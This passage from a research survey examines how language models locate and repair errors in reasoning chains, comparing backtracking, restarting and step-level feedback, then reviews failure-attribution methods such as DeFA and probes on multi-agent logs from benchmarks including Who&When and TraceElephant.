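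In one example, Qwen2.5-32B has to find the distance between two parallel lines and chooses a wrong method in step 3. It flags step 4 as the error, keeps the wrong method and gets another wrong answer. On the next attempt it returns to step 3, switches methods and gets the right distance, 7. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* addresses the problem of flagging a step that comes after the actual mistake. It also checks each part of a chain against what follows, then traces a visible contradiction back to its likely source.

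The larger models in this test are worse at deciding whether anything is wrong. With the better of two checking methods, the eight models together flagged 59 per cent of wrong initial answers and accepted 89 per cent of right ones. GPT-OSS-120B flagged 85 per cent of its wrong answers and accepted 96 per cent of its right ones, but Llama-3-70B flagged only 43 per cent of its wrong answers. Over repeated rounds of checking, the models wrongly flagged a growing share of the right answers still under review. The gap that Tyen and colleagues measured has therefore narrowed for the strongest models when they know an answer is wrong, but few systems have that information.

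### Telling the model which step is doubtful

Liu and colleagues tested whether their step-level confidence scores help a model revise its answer. They took MoreHopQA questions that a model had answered incorrectly and let it try once more. With step-level feedback, the success rate was up to 13.5 per cent higher than with answer-level feedback, and the stronger reasoning models gained most.

In one example, the model had to find the palindromic number closest to the year in which the publisher of the *Bellingham Review* was founded. It used 1977, the year the magazine began, instead of 1886, the year its publisher, Western Washington University, was founded. The scores flagged the early steps that relied on the wrong year, and the model then corrected itself. When given answer-level feedback instead, it did not find the mistake.

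The two prompts differ in more than the location of the error, however.

| Information in the prompt | Answer-level feedback | Step-level feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The previous answer, marked as wrong | yes | yes |
| The previous reasoning | no | yes |
| The low-confidence steps | no | yes |
| An instruction to give a different answer | no | yes |

The experiment shows that the complete step-level prompt helps, but not how much of the gain comes from the flags. A fairer control would use the same reasoning and instruction but flag random steps.

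*MMErroR* (2026) separates some of these factors, using 200 questions about images. Showing a model the faulty chain hardly improved its accuracy, while marking the step with the error gave a modest but consistent gain. Naming the type of error helped most. Knowing where the error is therefore seems to help somewhat by itself, although the marks in this test were always correct, and a confidence score can flag the wrong step.

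Liu and colleagues used only wrong answers, so their experiment could not measure how often repair makes a right answer wrong. Their step-level prompt would be risky in a system that doesn't know which answers are wrong. If the model followed the instruction to give a different answer, it would replace every right answer sent back because of a false flag with a wrong one.

The prompt that sends a step back does not have to say the step is wrong. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses such a prompt when a step's confidence is below 0.5, and reports an overall improvement. The step's apparent author can also matter. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), with about 30 tasks per setting, models corrected a false claim more often when the prompt presented it as someone else's.

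### Rewriting a rejected step before the chain continues

A system can also act on a flag while the model is still writing. Xiong and colleagues had their judge check each step as soon as it was written. If the judge rejected the step, the system deleted it and the generator tried again from the same point, up to five times. This procedure needs no information about the final answer. The table compares results with no judge, with a judge that only gives a score, and with a judge that writes an analysis before scoring.

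| Generator | Judge | MATH500 | Held-out NuminaMath | Tokens kept | Tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 44.7% | 17.6% | 616 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Scoring | 50.4% | 20.0% | 596 | 476 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Writing | 51.9% | 21.8% | 596 | 885 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 73.3% | 41.5% | 610 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Scoring | 76.7% | 45.8% | 641 | 220 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing | 79.0% | 47.5% | 653 | 295 |

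With the writing judge, accuracy rose by four to seven points. The final solutions stayed about as long as before, but the 1.5B generator produced 2.4 times as many tokens in total and the 7B generator 1.6 times as many.

These counts leave out the judge's own text. If the judge wrote 300 tokens about each of seven steps, the 7B system would generate about 3,050 tokens per problem, enough for five complete solutions. The comparison doesn't include a vote among five solutions or a whole-chain verifier choosing among them. It shows that regenerating rejected steps improves on a single chain, but not that it is better than using the same computation to generate several complete chains.

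A false flag probably does less damage here than when the generator revises a finished answer. The generator loses a sound step, but it usually writes another, which the judge also checks. The risk is greater if the judge consistently rejects an unusual but valid method, because its rejections then push the generator towards a different method in all five attempts.

### Keeping the beginning or starting again

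Going back to a flagged step has to compete with discarding the chain and starting again. Suppose a new attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time from a clean prefix, 15 per cent from a prefix that still contains the error, and 30 per cent from scratch. If the system goes back far enough with probability q, its chance of success is

0.40q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.25q

This exceeds 0.30 only if q is above 0.6. A system that goes back far enough less than 60% of the time should start again, unless repair saves enough tokens for extra attempts to make up the difference.

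In the most impressive results of Samanta and colleagues, an oracle told the models after each attempt whether the answer was right, and up to ten rounds of backtracking raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. Repeated attempts with such an oracle help even a model with no skill at finding errors. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94 per cent of the time. The study did not compare backtracking with starting from scratch using the same oracle.

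It does include a comparison without an oracle. Self-Refine, an older method, has the model criticise its solution and then rewrite the whole solution. Both methods started from the same solutions and could run for up to ten rounds. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Change with backtracking | Lead over Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 3B | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| Llama-3, 8B | +1.5 | +2.0 |
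| Llama-3, 70B | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | +15.9 | +1.1 |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | +22.2 | +2.4 |

Only the two leads of 3.7 points are statistically clear. GPT-OSS gains nearly as much when it rewrites the whole solution, so its large gains have little to do with going back to a particular step and probably come from the checking stage. The researchers switched off the model's usual hidden reasoning for the initial solutions, which averaged about 530 tokens for the 120B model. Checking took about 10,200 tokens per problem, compared with 400 for locating the error and 300 for rewriting. Passing the text of the check and the diagnosis to the new attempt raised the gain from 12.0 to 22.2 points. The model may have solved the problem while checking its first answer.

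*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compares continuing a partial chain with restarting from scratch. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, wrote chains for 89 MATH problems. Bulut cut these chains at various points and sampled continuations. Restarts got as many tokens as the prefix and continuation together. In all nine cases with exactly matched token budgets, continuing succeeded more often, by a median of 31 percentage points.

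These nine prefixes were known to be good, because at least six of eight continuations from each had succeeded. A prefix that ends just before a flagged step has no such guarantee. *Re²* (2026) counts how often continuing from the opening part of a wrong solution does markedly worse than solving the problem from scratch, and trains models to restart when their reasoning looks unpromising.

Even good prefixes helped mainly by saving tokens. With the largest restart budget, starting from scratch matched the success rate of continuing from the prefix in 9 of 13 cases. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model met Bulut's criteria for a prefix whose value fresh computation could not replace.

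Extra computation also helps some models much more than others. As the token budget increased from 1,024 to 8,192, the share of the harder problems that Ministral-3 solved from scratch rose from 0 to 79 per cent, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10 and 12 per cent.

Rechecking a step within the same chain seems a poor use of computation. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of failures in long chains, finds that a second check changes the verdict on a step in under 5 per cent of cases, and that later steps rarely use a repeated derivation. Branching may be more useful, since *Fork-Think with Confidence* matched the accuracy of separate chains with fewer tokens. However, it saves tokens by sharing the beginning of a chain, which does not require branching at an error.

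### When a flag raises final accuracy

Whether intervention pays depends on five quantities. Let a be the accuracy before intervention, h the share of wrong answers that the scorer flags (its hit rate), and f the share of right answers that it flags. Let r be the chance that intervention repairs a flagged wrong answer, and d the chance that it damages a flagged right one. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give the change in accuracy as

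Δ = (1 − a)·h·r − a·f·d

The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage. Accuracy rises if

h / f > a·d / ((1 − a)·r)

or, solved for the original accuracy, if a is below h·r / (h·r + f·d).

The table assumes a repair chance of 30 per cent and a damage chance of 15 per cent. The last row uses the 87 per cent false-alarm rate from the earlier example of a 40-step chain with a 5 per cent chance of a false flag at each step.

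| Flagging policy | Hit rate | False-flag rate | Change at 50% accuracy | Change at 70% | Change at 90% | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise every answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | +7.5 | −1.5 | −10.5 | 67% |
| Moderate threshold | 0.60 | 0.20 | +7.5 | +3.3 | −0.9 | 86% |
| Strict threshold | 0.30 | 0.05 | +4.1 | +2.2 | +0.2 | 92% |
| Any flag in a 40-step chain | 0.95 | 0.87 | +7.7 | −0.6 | −8.9 | 69% |

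At 50 per cent accuracy, the moderate threshold gains no more than revising every answer, but it needs fewer revisions. At 90 per cent, only the strict threshold avoids a loss, and its gain is tiny. Flagging a long chain whenever any step looks doubtful is almost the same as revising everything. *HalluPrism* (2026) draws the related conclusion that above 50 per cent accuracy, breaking one per cent fewer right answers is worth more than fixing one per cent more wrong ones.

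Samanta and colleagues found that when models checked themselves and no feedback was carried forward, backtracking corrected 10.8 per cent of wrong answers but made 3.9 per cent of right ones wrong. About half of the initial answers were right, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points. At the same rates, backtracking would lower accuracy if more than 73 per cent of the initial answers were right. If 90 per cent were right, accuracy would fall by 2.4 points.

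Chen and colleagues tested whether confidence scores could select whole answers, rather than steps, worth revising across 29 combinations of model and task. The smallest models changed many answers when they revised, but their confidence scores were too weak to select the right cases. The 4B to 12B models had better scores but rarely changed an answer. Selective revision looked worthwhile in only one combination, and the gain there was negligible on held-out data.

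They also show that an apparent repair may have nothing to do with reasoning. If a model runs out of tokens before it states its answer, the grader marks the problem wrong. A second attempt that states the same answer then counts as a correction. In the 12 combinations where this happened often enough to matter, these format effects were larger than the effects of changed answers. Studies of step-level repair should therefore separately report the cases where both answers were readable. The number of corrections is also not a good measure of success. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) finds that some methods correct themselves often and still have lower final accuracy.

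The same formula applies when a stronger model makes the repairs. In an example with 100 chains, 70 of them right, the moderate threshold flags 18 wrong answers and 14 right ones. If the stronger model repairs 60 per cent of the flagged wrong answers and damages 5 per cent of the flagged right ones, accuracy rises from 70 to about 80 per cent, with 32 calls to the stronger model. Revision by the original model would raise accuracy to 73.3 per cent. Declining to answer the flagged questions gives 56 right answers out of 68, an accuracy of 82 per cent, but 32 questions go unanswered, including 14 that the model had answered correctly.

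## Finding the failing step in agent logs

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, running code or passing work to other agents, and the system logs every step. When a run fails, a developer wants to know which step to fix. Researchers use the term failure attribution for the task of identifying the decisive step from the log of a failed run and, where several agents worked together, the agent responsible for it.

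### What makes a step decisive

The usual definition is counterfactual. In the version given by *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one corrects the action at step i and lets the run continue from there. If the run would now succeed, step i is a decisive error. Several steps can pass this test, so the target is the earliest:

i* = min { i : correcting step i turns the failure into a success }

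Suppose a school asks a team of agents what 90 pens will cost at the cheapest shop that delivers by Friday. The right answer is 45 dollars.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for prices and delivery days |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports prices from last year's list |
| 3 | Searcher | Notices the date and opens the new list: shop A charges 0.40 and delivers on Monday, shop B charges 0.50 and delivers on Thursday |
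| 4 | Planner | "Shop A is cheapest. Work out the price there." |
| 5 | Calculator | 90 × 0.40 = 36 |
| 6 | Checker | Approves 36 dollars |

The decisive step is 4, where the Planner does not account for the deadline. The first visible mistake is in step 2, but correcting it changes nothing, because the Searcher finds the new prices anyway. The arithmetic in step 5, where the wrong total first appears, is correct. A better check in step 6 could also have saved the run, but step 4 comes earlier. Under the first-error convention used for reasoning chains, the answer would be step 2. *DCFA* (2026) also separates finding the decisive error from listing all errors and from finding the mistake that sets off a cascade of others.

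*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failing step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. An error doesn't count while a later agent still has the job of catching it. By this rule, the failing step in the pens log is step 6, and the Checker is responsible. Two benchmarks can therefore label the same log differently.

### Three ways to read a log

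Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, has 184 logs of failed runs. Experts labelled each log with one agent and one decisive step. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench and require research on the web and in files. Some logs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, and the others come from Magentic-One, which uses a hand-designed team. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaptainAgent logs average 9 steps and the Magentic-One logs average 29.

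The benchmark came with three procedures for using a language model as a judge. In the first, the judge reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it identifies as the error. In the third, a binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this on that half until one step remains.

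The amount of text the judge has to read grows at different rates. The table counts only log text, at an assumed 500 tokens per step, and excludes instructions and the judge's replies.

| Procedure | Tokens read, 9 steps | Tokens read, 29 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 4,500 | 14,500 |
| Binary search | about 9,000 | about 29,000 |
| Step by step, to the end | 22,500 | 217,500 |

Step-by-step reading takes a lot of compute because the judge rereads all the earlier steps with each new one. For a log of n steps, it reads n(n + 1)/2 steps in total, or fewer if it stops early.

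Chen and colleagues report that, in the original tests, reading the whole log identified the right agent in 51 to 54 per cent of cases but the right step in only about 13 per cent. Reading step by step found the right step most often. In *DeFA* (October 2026), Deng, Zheng and colleagues repeated all three procedures and tested their own method, also called DeFA, with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table gives each method's range of accuracy across the three models, in per cent.

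| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.0–62.5 | 14.7–17.9 | 46.2–46.7 | 60.9–72.8 |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7 | 22.3–27.2 | 41.3–41.8 | 59.2–60.9 |
| Binary search | 54.9–64.1 | 31.5–37.5 | 44.6–49.5 | 60.9–64.7 |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3 | 48.9–52.7 | 55.4–57.1 | 69.0–71.7 |

As with older models, newer models are much better at identifying the responsible agent when they read the whole log than when they read it step by step, but worse at finding the exact step where the error occurred. To identify the agent, a judge has to know what each agent's job was and how the run ended, which only the whole log shows. It can also misplace the error and still name the right agent, because one agent usually takes several steps. Step-by-step reading makes the judge give a verdict on each step in turn.

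The judge that reads the whole log is off by exactly one step in about 30 per cent of logs, which also suggests a more mundane reason. It may identify the failure but miscount the steps, or select an instruction instead of the action that carried it out. If answers within one step count as correct, reading the whole log is more accurate than reading step by step for all three models.

### Long logs and missing information

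Stopping at the first suspicious step is risky in a long log because false alarms add up. If the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless steps, it has about an even chance of flagging one before it reaches a decisive error at step 15. Binary search requires fewer decisions but can't recover from a wrong one. A log of 29 steps takes about five decisions, and a judge that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time finds the failing step in a third of cases.

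Chen and colleagues found a different ranking of the three methods on their benchmark, TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs. The judge located 28.1 per cent of failing steps when it read the whole log, 16.7 per cent when it read step by step and 12.9 per cent when it used binary search. They suspect that their longer logs overfill the judge's context when it reads step by step. Their definition of the failing step may also contribute, because a judge that stops at the first mistake will often stop at a mistake that a later agent could still have caught.

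TraceElephant records each agent's inputs and outputs, while Who&When records only the outputs. Without the inputs and the system description, the accuracy of whole-log reading fell from 28 to 16 per cent for identifying the failing step and from 62 to 51 per cent for identifying the responsible agent. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21 per cent of Who&When cases cannot be reliably attributed from the outputs alone.

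Human experts also disagree about the failing step. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. The paper concludes that the poor results on Who&When reflect its single labels, not a weakness of the models. That goes too far, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so the figures don't show how often they would disagree about the earliest decisive one. The models rank the marked steps far better than chance, but that is easier than naming one step.

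### Tracing how a failure spreads

DeFA works out how the steps depend on each other before it chooses the failing step. It first links each request to its result and each instruction to the step that carried it out. A language model then adds links wherever a later step uses earlier content. For a long log, the model reads one segment in full and summaries of the others.

Next, the model picks out suspicious steps and traces where each one's information came from and whether later steps used, amplified or corrected its result. Finally, it compares these steps by assessing whether the agent could have acted correctly at each one and whether doing so would have prevented the failure.

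In an example from Who&When, a team of agents has to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. A browsing agent retrieves a table at step 12, an assistant compares the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the answer as five, when the correct answer is six. The retrieved table lists *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant leaves it out and counts the film below it instead. Linking the three steps shows that the retrieved information was correct and that the assistant misused it, so DeFA identifies step 16 as the failing step.

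DeFA's accuracy at finding the exact failing step is 12.5 to 21.2 percentage points higher than that of the best of the three original procedures, depending on the model. Its lead over newer methods is 7.6 to 9.8 points. The lead shrinks when near misses count. If any answer within three steps of the failing step is accepted, reading the whole log with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 72.8 per cent and DeFA scores 69.0 per cent. DeFA is therefore mainly better at choosing between neighbouring steps. It makes nearly nine model calls per log, while reading the whole log takes one.

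When Deng and colleagues removed the links showing how the failure spread but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent. The right step is among the candidates in 83.2 per cent of logs, so most of the remaining mistakes come from choosing the wrong candidate. Accuracy was also lower for longer logs, at 45.8 per cent for those of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2 per cent for those of 33 to 130.

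All the methods do much better on *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failed logs. The failing step in each log is known because the pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then injects a failure. On 300 of the text logs, the three original procedures found between 64.3 and 71.7 per cent of the failing steps, with no consistent ranking among them, and DeFA found 76.3 to 80.3 per cent. Cleaner labels probably explain part of the improvement, but an injected failure may also be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

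### What the judge's internal state contains

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a model that names the wrong step still represents the right one internally. They used logs with labelled failures to train a linear probe on the model's internal state at the end of each step. At test time, they took the step with the highest probe score as the predicted failing step.

They also tried to get this information into the model's answer, using a method they call grafting. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. Using the labelled logs, the researchers found some heads that tend to attend most to the failing step and others that strongly influence which step number the model writes. On a new log, the method picks a step by a vote among the first group of heads, then pushes the second group towards writing that step's number.

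The table gives the range of exact-step accuracy on Who&When, in per cent. The open models have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Models | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | Seven open models | 11.1–23.8 | 0–10.7 |
| Step by step | Seven open models | 7.9–22.2 | 0–10.7 |
| Grafting | Seven open models | 22.2–38.1 | 10.7–28.6 |
| Probe | Seven open models | 36.5–47.6 | 17.9–28.6 |
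| Direct prompting | Five closed models | 42.9–52.4 | 25.0–39.3 |

The probe outperforms both original procedures in the table by a wide margin with every open model, though the comparison did not include binary search. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. But unlike the prompted models, the probe was trained on labelled logs, so it may have learned regularities of the benchmark, such as where failures tend to occur or which agents tend to cause them. A probe trained only on a step's position and agent would help to settle this. The percentages imply a test set of 63 short logs and only 28 long ones, so each long log accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

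The paper also understates the effect of model capability. In its results, the closed models, which include GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, do far better than the small open ones when simply prompted. The best of them also beat the best probe on both kinds of log.

### Step scores left over from training

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, locate failures without a judge or labelled logs. They compare two versions of one model, before and after reinforcement learning. If π_ref(a|s) is the probability that the earlier version gives token a after text s, and π\*(a|s) the probability that the later version gives it, the token's progress advantage is

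A(s, a) = β log [π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

where β is a positive constant. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the model's average action in the same situation. Oh and colleagues prove that the formula gives this quantity exactly if training reached its optimum and π_ref was the model that training penalised it for moving away from. In practice, neither condition is certain for released models.

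Subtracting the logarithms removes some of the harmless uncertainty in ordinary token probabilities. Suppose training raises the probability of an unusual but useful tool call from 0.02 to 0.08. The token is still unlikely, but with β = 1 its advantage is 1.39. A common word whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30 has an advantage of −0.69. The method combines the token values in each step and selects the step with the lowest score.

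On the long, hand-designed logs in Who&When, progress advantage rivals *AgenTracer*, an 8B model trained for this task on logs labelled by replaying runs with corrections and by injecting faults. Oh and colleagues present the result as a chart without exact figures and do not compare their method with the three original procedures, so progress advantage can't be ranked against DeFA. They also chose the way of combining token values that worked best for each task, which favours their method.

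### What carries over to a single chain

A judge that reads the log step by step sees only what came before, as a step-level scorer does. A judge that reads the whole log has the same context as a whole-chain scorer, but it can still name a step. Later context can be essential for finding that step, because a bad plan may look reasonable until the steps that depend on it fail. In the Magentic-One runs of TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues located 8 per cent of the failures in the first third of the log, 19 per cent in the middle and 52 per cent in the last third. Later context also helped a verifier locate errors in mathematical chains. DeFA's dependency tracing could plausibly help there too, since the steps of a chain also build on earlier results, but it has been tested only on agents.

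These accuracies do not carry over to a single chain with no reference answer, because every log in these benchmarks is known to have failed. Someone with such a chain first has to find out whether anything is wrong. A method that always names a step, such as the one with the lowest progress advantage, can do well on Who&When, but it would get an F1 of zero on ProcessBench because it would never judge a chain to be free of errors.

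Agents' actions also have effects outside the text. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can't take back an email or restore a deleted file to retry a step, and that tools and users may respond differently the second time. This rules out many of the rollouts that researchers use to label reasoning steps. Chen and colleagues had a system that could be rerun, but replaying suspected steps raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. Pure reasoning has no outside effects, so a researcher can correct a step and sample as many continuations as the budget allows to test directly whether the correction changes the outcome.

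An agent's log also contains evidence that the model did not write. Checking the assistant's answer against the retrieved film table proved that the assistant had misread the table, and the calculator results in the tool-use comparison by Mavi and colleagues allow a similar check. In a chain without tools, a judge has to check a step such as 90 − 35 = 65 by doing the arithmetic itself.
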